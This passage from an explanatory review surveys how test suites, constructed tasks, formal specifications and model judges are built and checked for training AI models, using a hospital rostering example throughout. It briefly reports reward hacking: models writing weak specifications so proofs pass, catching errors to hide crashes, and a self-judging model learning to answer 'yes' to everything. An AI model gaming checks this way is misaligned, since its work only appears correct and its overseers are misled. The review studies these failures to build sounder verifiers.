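He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two ways. They fine-tuned it on about 5,000 of its own solutions, which they chose using HardTestGen's tests. In the reinforcement learning runs, it received a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single attempt solves, and pass@10 is the share that at least one of ten attempts solves.

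| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions that failed the tests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions that passed the tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The evaluation used 105 problems, so each problem changes the score by almost one percentage point. Reinforcement learning with HardTestGen's tests raised pass@1 by about one problem, which is too little to conclude much from. The pass@10 result is better evidence, because the model solved 68 problems after training with HardTestGen's tests and 60 after training with TACO's.

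Fine-tuning lowered pass@1 even when every solution in the training data had passed the tests. Training on random solutions lowered it more than training on solutions that had all failed, which is hard to explain unless the figures are noisy by a point or two. The results suggest that better tests help training, but they don't show how much.

### Working without reference programs

An appendix to *HARDTESTGEN* describes a version for problems that have no reference program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility without regard to speed. This is often easier for models than writing an efficient solution. One problem asks whether two rows of cards can match after the player replaces the wildcards. The model could not solve it directly, but its brute-force program tried every replacement and was right on all the small inputs.

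The model next writes a validator and ten generators for small edge cases, and the brute-force program computes the expected outputs. An eleventh test uses the largest input the problem allows. The brute-force program is too slow to produce an expected output for this test, so any program that prints something before the time limit passes.

The researchers compared this version with AceCoder, in which a model writes 20 complete tests and a stronger model's solution filters them. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, the brute-force method accepted 17.7% of wrong programs (FPR) and 97.8% of correct ones (TPR), while AceCoder accepted 32.5% and 97.4%. If 30% of programs were correct, these rates would give a precision of 70% for the brute-force method and 56% for AceCoder.

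The hospital could use the same method for requests that are hard to check, such as finding the roster with the fewest agency nurses. A toy ward with three nurses and four nights has only 4,096 ways to assign shifts, so a program can try them all and find the minimum. The hospital could then test whether its scheduling software finds the same minimum on many toy wards.

Brute force doesn't help if the model misreads the request, for instance by taking "a week" to run from Monday to Sunday. This happens less often with contest problems because problem setters try to state every rule.

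### Adding tests and rejecting correct programs

A program passes a suite only if it passes every test, so adding a test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. Adding tests therefore never increases false positives and never reduces false negatives.

Adding good tests can raise precision a lot while lowering TPR only slightly. For the 7B model's programs, going from direct inputs to the full HardTestGen suite raised average precision from 42.4% to 79.2% and lowered TPR from 92.3% to 91.7%. A few of the TPRs for other programs rise as the suite grows, which is impossible if the programs, labels and test results stay the same. Timing noise or the sampling of programs for the online judge may have caused these increases.

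Harder tests can also reject correct programs even when the tests' inputs and expected outputs are valid. He and colleagues compared HardTestGen with SymPrompt, which writes tests to reach as many lines of code as possible, on one correct program and three slow ones for a Codeforces problem. SymPrompt's inputs were tiny, and all four programs passed. HardTestGen's large inputs caught the three slow programs but also made the correct one time out.

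Small error rates add up over a suite. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of rejecting every correct program, independently of the other tests. With 40 tests per problem, 67% of problems would have a usable suite, and with 200 tests only 13% would. False rejections built up in the same way across SPADE's assertions.

To catch this kind of damage, a developer can run positive controls on each new test and investigate every failure. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They wanted to reward models for writing fast programs, but the original tests in their dataset took 0.088 seconds on average, too little to tell fast programs from slow ones.

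For each problem, a model wrote 10 input generators, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each. They kept only tests on which human solutions agreed, and used verified correct and incorrect submissions as controls. A surprising failure could come from a bad test, a mislabelled program, or an unsuitable problem, so they removed some of each, including problems with few correct solutions or a high false positive rate.

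This left 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems, with 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 larger tests for speed. The remaining problems are probably easier to verify than the dropped ones, so error rates measured on them would be too low for the whole collection.

The new correctness tests had mixed effects on training. The table compares models trained with the original tests to models trained with the larger set, before the researchers added any reward for speed.

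| Model | Researchers' benchmark, original → added tests | LiveCodeBench, original → added tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% → 46.7% | 44.2% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8% → 56.4% | 52.7% → 50.7% |
| CWM 32B | 69.8% → 71.5% | 56.4% → 55.3% |

All three models improved on the researchers' own benchmark, where the generated tests help to decide which programs count as correct, but got worse on LiveCodeBench, an outside benchmark. Though the differences are small, they show why the builder of a test suite should not rely on the same kind of tests to measure how much training with the suite helps.

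One control is rarely enough. A test that wrongly rejects 30% of correct programs has a 70% chance of accepting one randomly chosen control, but only a 6% chance of accepting eight. The controls should also differ from one another, which the self-tests in VerifierBench often did not. Measuring the suite's TPR requires fresh controls from the audit split.

### Faulty programs as probes of a suite

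Known-correct programs show whether a test suite is too strict, but checking whether it is too lenient requires faulty programs. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used faulty programs to build a suite called RobustTests. They started with CodeContests+, which has about 100 tests for each of its 11,636 problems.

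A model writes many faulty programs for a problem, and the system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. Zhang and colleagues call these "near-correct", although a program that passes only one test in 100 would qualify. When several programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, the system keeps only one.

The model then receives batches of these faulty programs and writes new tests meant to make at least one program in the batch fail. A validator removes invalid inputs, and a reference program recomputes the outputs. The system drops any test that all the faulty programs pass.

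Many of the remaining tests catch the same faulty programs. To avoid filling the suite with near-duplicates, the system records which faulty programs pass each test, groups tests with similar records, and picks from each group in turn.

Suppose three checkers for the hospital's rule against more than three nights in a row are faulty. The first rejects three nights in a row, the second counts total nights instead of consecutive ones, and the third restarts its count on the first of each month. Four tests using mid-month schedules might expose each of the first two checkers twice and miss the third. Grouping the tests by the checker they expose would keep one for each of the first two and make room for a test in which a nurse works the last three nights of March and the first night of April.

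Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems with several test suites, each cut to roughly 40 tests per problem. They also tried a partial-credit reward, in which a program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. If one bad test out of 40 rejects a correct program, the program still earns 0.0975, slightly more than programs that fail more tests.

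| Tests used in training | Reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | Pass or fail | 65.75 |
| HardTestGen, reimplemented | Pass or fail | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | Pass or fail | 65.41 |
| RobustTests without the validator | Pass or fail | 66.02 |
| RobustTests | Pass or fail | 67.84 |
| RobustTests | Partial credit | 68.39 |

The reported gain of 3 points combines the effects of new tests and a new reward. With the pass-or-fail reward unchanged, the new tests account for about 2.4 points. Choosing a varied set of existing tests, with no new ones, raised the score to 66.91. HardTestGen did no better than tests written directly by a model, which is surprising given its much higher precision. The comparison used the researchers' own reimplementation of HardTestGen, so it may understate the method's performance.

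The validator rejected about 30% of the raw tests, but when the researchers inspected the accepted ones by hand, about 10% were still invalid. If these invalid tests were spread evenly and each rejected every correct program, hardly any correct program would pass a suite of 40 tests. So either many of them are harmless, perhaps because correct programs often treat an invalid input as the reference program does, or they are concentrated in a few problems. Partial credit added 1.2 points without the validator and 0.6 with it, as one would expect if partial credit protects against bad tests.

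The share of faulty programs that a suite rejects also gives a rough score for the suite. This score has the same weakness as one based on planted errors in rosters.

### Test writers trained against programs

A fixed collection of faulty programs stops being useful once the test writer can expose the fault in every one. Li and colleagues' system, ATGen, keeps supplying harder programs. The test writer gets a problem and a faulty program and writes one test. It earns a reward if a trusted program confirms the expected output, another if the test also exposes the fault, and a third for using the right format.

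Once the test writer can write a test that a program fails, GPT-4o-mini samples new solutions to the same problem. The system looks for one that passes the writer's latest test but fails the human-written tests, and uses it as the next target. Li and colleagues sampled ordinary attempts instead of asking for deliberate bugs, because deliberate bugs might not resemble real ones.

| Test writer | Right outputs | Right output and fault exposed |
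|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen 7B, fixed faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen 7B, new faulty programs | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and supplying harder programs added 3 points. On the hardest third of cases for the untrained 7B model, ATGen exposed 21.1% of faults, barely more than GPT-4-turbo's 20.1%.

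ATGen's tests would make a poor suite if a program had to pass all of them. Only 74.4% of their expected outputs are right, so if the errors are independent, a correct program would pass ten tests only about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues instead used the tests to rank several programs for the same problem and chose the one that passed the most. With ten tests, the chosen program was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 38.3% for human-written tests. As with CoSPlay, ranking can work even when some outputs are wrong, as long as the errors don't favour wrong programs.

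*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids the problem of predicting outputs by using tests that need only inputs. In each round, one model writes 16 programs per problem, then 16 inputs meant to make those programs crash or run forever. The model learns to produce inputs on which some programs fail and others finish. The system discards any input on which every program fails, since the input may be invalid.

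These tests can't detect a program that finishes normally and prints a wrong answer. When Chambon and colleagues trained a 7B model with a reward for speed alone, leaving answers unchecked, none of its programs were correct. Huang and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to hide crashes by catching every error.

ACE trains without ground-truth code, as its abstract says, but it still needs ground-truth tests. It learns only from programs that pass at least 80% of those tests and at least 30% of the adversarial ones.

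After five rounds of ACE, Qwen3-4B's pass@1 rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. The evidence that the adversarial inputs caused these gains is weaker. In the ablation experiment, replacing the trained adversary with random tests lowered the CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%. But full ACE, with the same model and number of rounds, scored 46.7% in the main results, and even the untrained model scored 41.7%. The paper doesn't explain why the ablation's 34.8% is so much lower.

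The methods differ in what trusted material they need.

| Method | Source of the expected output | Trusted material needed |
|---|---|---|
| HardTestGen | Agreement between reference programs | Human-written reference programs |
| HardTestGen's brute-force version | A model's brute-force program | None to build the suite |
| Chambon and colleagues | Agreement between human solutions | Original tests and labelled submissions |
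| RobustTests | A reference program | A reference program and existing tests |
| ATGen | The trained test writer | A trusted program and human-written tests, for training only |
| ACE | None, since only crashes and timeouts count | Ground-truth tests for choosing programs |

The hospital could use the crash tests immediately, because they require no labels. It could run each candidate checker on rosters with an empty ward, a leap day or a shift that crosses midnight. Any checker that crashes on a valid roster needs repair. A checker that accepts every roster would pass all of these tests, so the hospital also needs rosters with known verdicts.

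The managers can supply those verdicts faster if the rosters are small. A manager can judge one nurse's pattern over ten days in seconds but needs far longer to judge a whole ward's month. Single-nurse patterns suit rules about one nurse, such as limits on night shifts and the rest between shifts. Rules about the ward, such as having two nurses every night, need at least a few complete rosters.

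## Tasks created together with their checkers

So far the hospital has started from a manager's request and tried to build a checker for it. It could also start from a roster it knows is valid and write a request that the roster satisfies, which guarantees that the request has an answer. A hospital with years of old rosters could make thousands of these requests and train a model on them.

### From a finished roster to a request

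In a toy example, a ward has three nurses and four nights to cover. In one valid roster, Priya is off on the second night, one colleague is off on the first, the other is off on the third, and all three work the fourth. A model reads the roster and writes a request for at least two nurses every night, no more than three nights in a row for anyone, and the second night off for Priya.

The checker should test the three conditions, with the original roster as a positive control. The simplest checker would compare each answer with the original roster. It would never accept a wrong answer, but it would reject 17 correct ones, because 18 of the 4,096 possible rosters satisfy the request.

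If the checker accepts the original roster, the hospital knows that the request has a solution and that the checker doesn't wrongly reject that solution. It doesn't yet know whether the checker rejects wrong rosters, because a checker that accepts everything would also accept the original. To find out, the hospital can alter the roster to break one condition at a time, for instance by moving Priya's night off from the second night to the fourth, and see whether the checker rejects each altered version.

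The conditions can also be wrong. A model may mistake a coincidence for a requirement and require Priya to work exactly three nights. It may also leave out a rule. An old roster probably gives everyone eleven hours' rest between shifts, but a checker derived from a request that omits this rule won't test for it.

### What each method checks

Comparing an answer with a stored one is safe if the task has only one right answer. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) designs its tasks to have only one. It first writes a blueprint, which sets out how to reach the answer, what data the environment must contain and what the verifier will check. It then builds the environment, usually a database, and adds misleading records. To get the expected answer, it runs the blueprint's derivation on the finished database, so a figure that the model made up while planning can't become the answer.

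In one task, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, arrived on time, and find the policy that requires 90%. The database also contains an 85% target for a different measure, and 12 deliveries filed under a retired name for the metals category.

AutoGym then checks that the misleading records don't affect the answer and that no other answer is equally defensible. The second check is partly a matter of judgement, because a manager might reasonably want to count the 12 deliveries that the verifier's answer leaves out. Counting them would give a rate between 72% and 83%, depending on how many were on time, but the verifier accepts only rates within one point of 81.25%.

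Another published example contains a mistake. The task asks which schools fall short of a target for completing evaluations on time, and by how much. The data for one school show 20 of 24 evaluations on time, which is 83.3%, but the percentage column and the expected answer both use 84.6%. The verifier allows an error of half a percentage point, so it would reject an answer calculated from the counts. Deriving the expected answer from the finished database doesn't prevent this kind of error if the database is inconsistent.

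Many of AutoGym's first drafts were faulty. In the harder of two configurations, it generated 350 tasks and kept 280 after three rounds of repair. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 over eight attempts on 57% of the tasks (about 200) before repair and 39% (about 109) after. Noronha and colleagues attribute the difference to defects in the environments, answers and verifiers. A developer who assumed that low scores meant difficult tasks would have kept many broken ones.

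In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent use screenshots to rebuild real websites, each with its own database. Their system, VeriEnv, produced 7,400 tasks on 149 sites. For each task, a model writes an instruction and a validation program that queries the database directly. One instruction is to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program sorts the listings by price and returns the first, and the system builds a judge that looks for this result in the web agent's answer.

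A validation program checks the database directly and bypasses the web pages, so a successful run shows that the database contains an answer but not that an agent can reach it through the pages. Four graduate students tested a sample of 30 sites and tasks. Search worked 81% of the time, 90% of the tasks were executable, and the judge's verdict was correct for 76%.

Wrong verdicts most often occurred because resetting a site filled its database with different random data, leaving the judge with an outdated answer. Running the validation program again after each reset fixes this. Chae and colleagues defend the judges as deterministic and easy to audit, but determinism also means that a judge with the wrong answer will repeat the same error on every run.

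*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. The system starts from an existing task and measures how often the current model solves it. A model then makes the task harder, easier or merely different by rewriting the instruction, files, reference solution and tests together. The system accepts the new task only if the reference solution passes the tests.

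The paper accurately describes this as certifying "internal task consistency". The solution and the tests come from the same rewrite, so both may share a misreading of the instruction. The rule also doesn't require any wrong solution to fail. An easy addition would be to run the tests before anyone has attempted the task, since tests that already pass can't detect whether the agent did anything. Catching subtler gaps would require running the tests on faulty solutions, as with test suites for existing problems.

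### Generated tasks that nobody can complete

A reference solution at least rules out impossible tasks, which are common. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 500 small websites in areas such as banking and healthcare, with tasks to carry out on them. A search found solutions for only 48.6% of the tasks.

The search begins at a task's starting state and tries every available action, then every action from each new state, up to a fixed number of steps. A task counts as executable if the search reaches a state that meets the task's completion condition. The search may miss some possible tasks because their solutions take more steps than the limit allows.

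Ordinary code checks the sites for broken links, unreachable pages and references to missing database fields. GPT-4, in four separate roles, checks for faults that take more interpretation, such as a product with two prices or a workflow with a missing step. The system fixes a fault only after fixing the ones it depends on, then rechecks the affected pages and tasks, and repeats the process.

| Sites | Tasks with a solution found | Tasks that people completed |
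|---|---|---|
| As generated | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| After checks by code only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| After the full repair process | 94.8% | 91.4% |

Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model with under 10 million parameters. It completed 58.7% of tasks on generated sites that it hadn't seen in training. When they removed the component that looks for impossible tasks, 75.6% of the tasks were executable and the model's success rate fell to 38.5%. Removing the partial credit for progress lowered the success rate to 42.6%.

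The search relies on the completion condition, so a task is more likely to pass if its condition is too loose. The published algorithm tests the condition before taking any action, so a task whose condition already holds at the start counts as executable, with a solution of no steps. Requiring the condition to be false at the start would remove such tasks.

The hospital could run scheduling software on each generated request to see whether any roster satisfies it. This check matters most if a model derived the request from a real roster and then edited it, because that roster may no longer satisfy the request.

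### Proofs and the specifications they rely on

Tests and searches cover only some cases, but formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The specification consists of preconditions, which define the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. In Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, the developer writes the program, the specification and some hints, and the solver Z3 tries to complete the proof.

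A successful proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what anyone wanted. Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input isn't enough, since a list of zeros would pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Scheduling tasks can have the same problem, since an empty roster breaks no rule about consecutive nights.

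*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases to look for gaps of this kind. The system starts from programming contest problems that have Python solutions and tests. A model writes a Dafny specification, which the system freezes before the model writes the program and proof. The model may add postconditions later but not remove any, which stops it from weakening the specification to make the proof easier.

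Before freezing a specification, the system uses known inputs and outputs to check whether the specification accepts correct outputs (soundness) and rejects wrong ones (completeness). The table shows these checks for the faulty sorting specification, using the input [3, 1, 2] and its correct output [1, 2, 3].

| Check | What the prover tries to show | Result for "the output is in ascending order" |
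|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The correct output meets the specification | Succeeds, as it should |
| Completeness by contradiction | No other output meets the specification | Fails, because [] also meets it |
| Completeness by perturbation | A chosen wrong output meets the specification | Fails for [2, 1, 3] but succeeds for [], which exposes the gap |

The contradiction check is the strongest, but a failure is hard to interpret because the prover often can't find a proof even when one exists. The check also assumes that each input has only one right output. A perfect specification for the toy roster request would fail it, because 18 rosters are correct.

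The perturbation check is easier to run, but its result depends on which wrong outputs the model tries. The paper's examples include lists with two items swapped. Swapping two different items in a sorted list puts it out of order, so the faulty specification would reject every such list and appear sound.

A model judge sees the results and gives feedback for the next draft. Every finished program must also pass the test cases, which rules out a program that always returns an empty list. But a correct program can still pass with a specification that is too weak, and a model trained on the pair may learn to write weak specifications. In one example that Bakšys and colleagues generated without the checks, a program to test whether a list forms an arithmetic progression had no postconditions. A program that always answered "yes" would have met that specification.

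*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) removes the original problem. A proposer model writes specifications for Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and a solver model writes programs and proofs to meet them. The solver then trains on its verified programs. The proposer receives past specifications, labelled by how often the solver succeeded, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.

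Nobody has described these tasks in words, so the specifications can't misrepresent anyone's intention. They can still be pointless, because the system removes duplicates and malformed specifications but doesn't test whether anyone would want a program that met them. Verus can fail to prove a correct program, so Wilf and colleagues train only on accepted programs and avoid methods that would penalise rejected ones.

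### Constructed tasks and real requests

Most of these studies also tested the trained models on external benchmarks. The table compares Wilf and colleagues' model with one trained only on the problems they started from, and each of the other models with the same model before training.

| Source of training tasks | Model | Test | Comparison | With constructed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite, tasks on five sandboxed sites | 7.9% | 13.9% |
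| Chae and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mind2Web-Online, tasks on live websites | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Chae and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Mind2Web-Online | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 35B | tb-2.0, terminal tasks | 23.0% | 29.4% |
| Bakšys and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | DafnySynthesis, best of five attempts | 15.8% | 65.8% |
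| Wilf and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | MBPP-Verified, short Rust problems | 11.0% | 25.3% |

The largest gain, on DafnySynthesis, is the hardest to interpret because the model writes its own specifications. An answer counts as a success if the program verifies and its specification is non-trivial, so some successful programs may have been verified against a specification that doesn't match the task. Without the soundness and completeness checks, the DafnySynthesis score was 58.4%. On DafnyBench, which supplies the specifications, removing the checks made almost no difference (56.9% with them and 56.4% without).

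The terminal result shows that constructed tasks help, but not how much the acceptance rule contributes, because the three simpler ways of generating tasks, which gave scores between 24.1% and 27.3%, used the same rule. Noronha and colleagues' training evidence is even weaker. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model and report that its reward rose over 500 steps on AutoGym's own tasks, which doesn't show that it improved at anything else.

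Tasks on live websites come closest to what people want agents to do. Both models improved on these tasks, even though Chae and colleagues excluded the test sites from training. However, a model judge scored the results, and both trained models still failed at least three-quarters of the tasks. Some skill therefore carries over from constructed tasks to real websites, but the gains are far too small for success on the constructed tasks to predict success on real sites.

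Real requests can also be impossible to satisfy, a case these benchmarks mostly leave out. A request derived from a valid roster always has a solution, but a short-staffed ward may ask for something impossible over Christmas. A model trained only on solvable requests may then break a rule without saying so. The hospital could add impossible requests to the training set, for example by removing nurses until an exhaustive search finds no valid roster, and reward the model for explaining the conflict. AutoGym does something similar with questions whose correct answer is "none".

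Managers also leave some conditions unstated, such as rest between shifts. A constructed request tends to state every condition that its checker tests, so the model could score well on thousands of them without learning to allow for that rest. To find out whether it has learned the unstated conditions, the hospital has to give the trained model managers' real requests and have the managers judge the rosters.

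## Model judges, checklists and the checking of critiques

Suppose the ward manager wants each December roster to include a note explaining the Christmas shifts to staff and apologising for them. Code can't check whether the explanation makes sense to a tired nurse, so the hospital needs a model judge. The hospital then has to decide what to ask the judge, how to turn its replies into a verdict, and what to do when it rejects a good note for a fault the note doesn't have.

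### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge that answers "yes" or "no" first assigns a probability to each word. Su and colleagues, in their work on college exam questions, used these probabilities as a soft reward:

reward = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

An answer that the judge would accept with probability 0.7 earns 0.7, where a yes-or-no verdict would give it 1 or 0.

They also trained a small judge by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 verdicts. To collect the verdicts, they ran reinforcement learning on another 7B model with 40,000 exam questions, sampled four answers to each, and had a 72-billion-parameter model mark every answer against the expert's reference. The answers came from a model that was still learning, so they varied in quality and formatting, much as the answers in later training runs would. The judge reads only the last line of an answer, so it doesn't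 check the reasoning.

The table shows accuracy after training with each reward under three training algorithms. The model started at 15.0%.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| Trained 7B judge, yes or no | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Trained 7B judge, probability | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 72B judge, probability | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
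| Untrained 7B judge, probability | 10.9% | 0.3% | 27.1% |

Under REINFORCE, replacing exact matching with the trained judge's verdicts added 3.1 points, and using its probabilities added another 3.9. On school mathematics, the probabilities gave no clear benefit. Only about 9% of a sample of these soft rewards fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so most were already close to a yes or no.

With the untrained 7B judge, two of the algorithms made the model worse than it was before training. Su and colleagues think small judges give correct answers very low probabilities, even when their yes-or-no verdicts would be right. The low probabilities did less harm under GRPO, possibly because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

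The 72B model used to train the judge also appears to have graded the final test. If it tends to accept certain wrong answers, a model trained on its verdicts could learn to produce those answers and score well. It disagreed with human annotators on about 7% of 500 answers. That rate is as large as the gain over exact matching, though the mistakes would have to favour one trained model heavily to explain the whole gain.

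Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied the same idea to judges with no special training. They ask a judge to rate an attempt at a task on a scale with 20 levels, and weight each level by its probability:

score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ P(level) × level

The test used pairs of attempts, one right and one wrong, from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for command-line agents. A judge that reported only its most likely level gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, whereas the weighted scores never tied.

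Removing ties also creates mistakes. For one pair of attempts at speeding up a database query, an ordinary five-level judge favoured the correct attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88. The weighted 20-level score favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the five-level judge's ties by coin toss would have brought its total to about 56 correct, so the probabilities contained useful information. But a developer who could send ties to a person might prefer the five-level judge, because it never favoured the wrong attempt in these trials.

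Increasing the number of levels from one to 20 raised the accuracy of comparisons from 73.1% to 77.5%, and increasing the number of repeats from one to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Three narrower criteria gave accuracies of 75.2% to 76.4% when used separately and 78.3% when used together. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from repeats to biases that recur on harder examples.

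They then used the scores to choose among several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench V2, this raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, and a perfect judge would have raised it to 84.4%. These gains were 38% and 25%, respectively, of what a perfect judge would have achieved. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated medical records, the rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

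These results, like Weaver's, measure how well a judge picks among attempts, so the hospital would still need its labels to set an acceptance threshold.

### Turning a request into a checklist

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, divide the judgement into smaller questions with a method they call Soft-RLVR. Before training starts, a model reads each request and writes a list of yes-or-no questions, with the most important first. The answers should all be "yes" if and only if the response is completely correct. The instructions forbid questions about anything inessential. Most lists have five to eight questions.

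During training, the judge sees the request, the response and one question at a time. The reward is the share of questions the judge answers with "yes".

The hospital's list might have separate questions for whether the note explains why the ward needs extra staff, apologises, tells people how to swap shifts, and avoids mentioning anyone's health. Asking whether the note is engaging would be over-specification, since the manager didn't request that. A single question about whether the note both explains the shifts and apologises for them would be too broad, because a note that did only one would get no credit.

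Averaging the answers lets the model learn even when no sampled response meets every requirement, because a note that meets three of the four requirements scores higher than one that meets two. It also reduces noise. If the judge's mistakes on K questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K).

However, the model also earns reward for unacceptable responses. A note that reveals a colleague's illness but meets every other requirement earns 0.75, the same as one that only lacks an apology. The hospital could avoid this by making privacy a condition for any reward.

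Dash and colleagues work out when a checklist is guaranteed to give a better training signal than a single verdict on the whole response. With an eight-question checklist and the error rates of the smaller judge they used, the guarantee covers a wrong response only if it meets three or fewer of the eight requirements. Checklists may still help outside that range, but the guarantee doesn't cover near misses, which become more common as a model improves.

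The researchers tested the method by training Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 56,339 requests with the kinds of constraint used in IFEval. Code can check all these constraints, which gave the researchers an oracle, but the method's rewards came only from model judges and checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. The IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training with the code checks as the reward gave 88.9%.

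To separate the effects of the checklist and the judge, the researchers varied each one in shorter runs.

| Source of the checklist | IFEval score, 20B judge | IFEval score, 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

With the smaller judge, replacing Command R7B's checklists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points, and using the true constraints added another 3.5. Switching to the larger judge added 5.9 points with the weakest checklists but only 0.7 with the true constraints. The judge still has to reach some minimum standard, since the score stayed at 73.8% when the untrained Command R7B judged responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

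This is encouraging for the hospital, because its notes have much the same requirements every time. The managers could write one good checklist by hand, and in this experiment a good checklist helped more than switching to a judge six times the size. But the experiment covered only requirements that code can check. Judges may do worse on questions such as whether an explanation makes sense.

Dash and colleagues also measured the judges' errors on responses from the untrained model, taking the code checks as the truth.

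| Judge | What it judged | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | Whole response | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 20B | One constraint | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 120B | Whole response | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 120B | One constraint | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The rates for single constraints are much better, but judging one constraint is easier than judging a whole response. Suppose a response has to satisfy five constraints and the hospital accepts it only if the 20B judge says "yes" to all five. If the judge's errors are independent, the hospital accepts a correct response about 51% of the time, hardly more often than when the judge assesses the whole response at once. It accepts a response that breaks one constraint about 16% of the time. J therefore rises from 0.14 to about 0.34, a much smaller improvement than it appears from the table.

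Some of the judges' disagreements with the code checks may not be mistakes. The researchers give the example of a request for two science fiction books, where the response lists *1984* and *Brave New World*. Code that counts the items would accept this response, but a judge might object that the books are political fiction.

That may be why verdicts on whole responses worked better as rewards than their low J suggests. With the 20B judge, training with them gave 80.8%, below the checklist's 84.2%. With the 120B judge, it gave 85.6%, slightly above the checklist's 85.0%. Checklists mainly helped the weaker judge in this experiment.

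### When a model judges its own responses

Running a separate judge takes a lot of computation, and a developer may not have a stronger model to use. Dash and colleagues therefore had Command R7B judge its own responses, training the same weights for both jobs. Within 400 training steps, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. As a judge, the model had started answering "yes" to almost every question about every response.

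With a fixed judge, a model can increase its reward only by writing responses the judge prefers. When the same weights both write and judge the responses, an update that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" as a judge also raises the reward, and the training objective doesn't separate this from better writing. The model is also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it produces most easily.

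Soft-SVeRL, the stabilised version, trains the model as a judge at the same time. Some training examples come from a fixed set with known labels, and others from the model's recent responses, which the system labels using several votes on each question. It records a "yes" if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and a "no" if at most 37.5% are, and leaves out the cases in between. It also penalises "yes" votes on responses that failed any part of the checklist. This penalty discourages some correct votes, since a response can fail one requirement and meet the others.

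After 100 steps, the model scored 74.8% with the labelled examples and a strong penalty, and 75.6% with a weaker penalty. Adding its own recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and increasing the votes per question from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. This was a gain of about three points, compared with more than eight from the separate 20B judge after 200 steps. The stabilised runs were also much shorter than the run that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would keep working in a longer run. They also needed labels for individual checklist questions, which is another reason for the hospital's managers to grade each criterion separately.

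### Rewarding a judge for finding faults in proofs

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language is harder to judge than a note, because one subtle mistake can invalidate pages of sound argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a judge for such proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* and used it to train a model to write proofs. Their system is the most complete example of bootstrapping a verifier, because it starts from human labels and ends by labelling its own training data.

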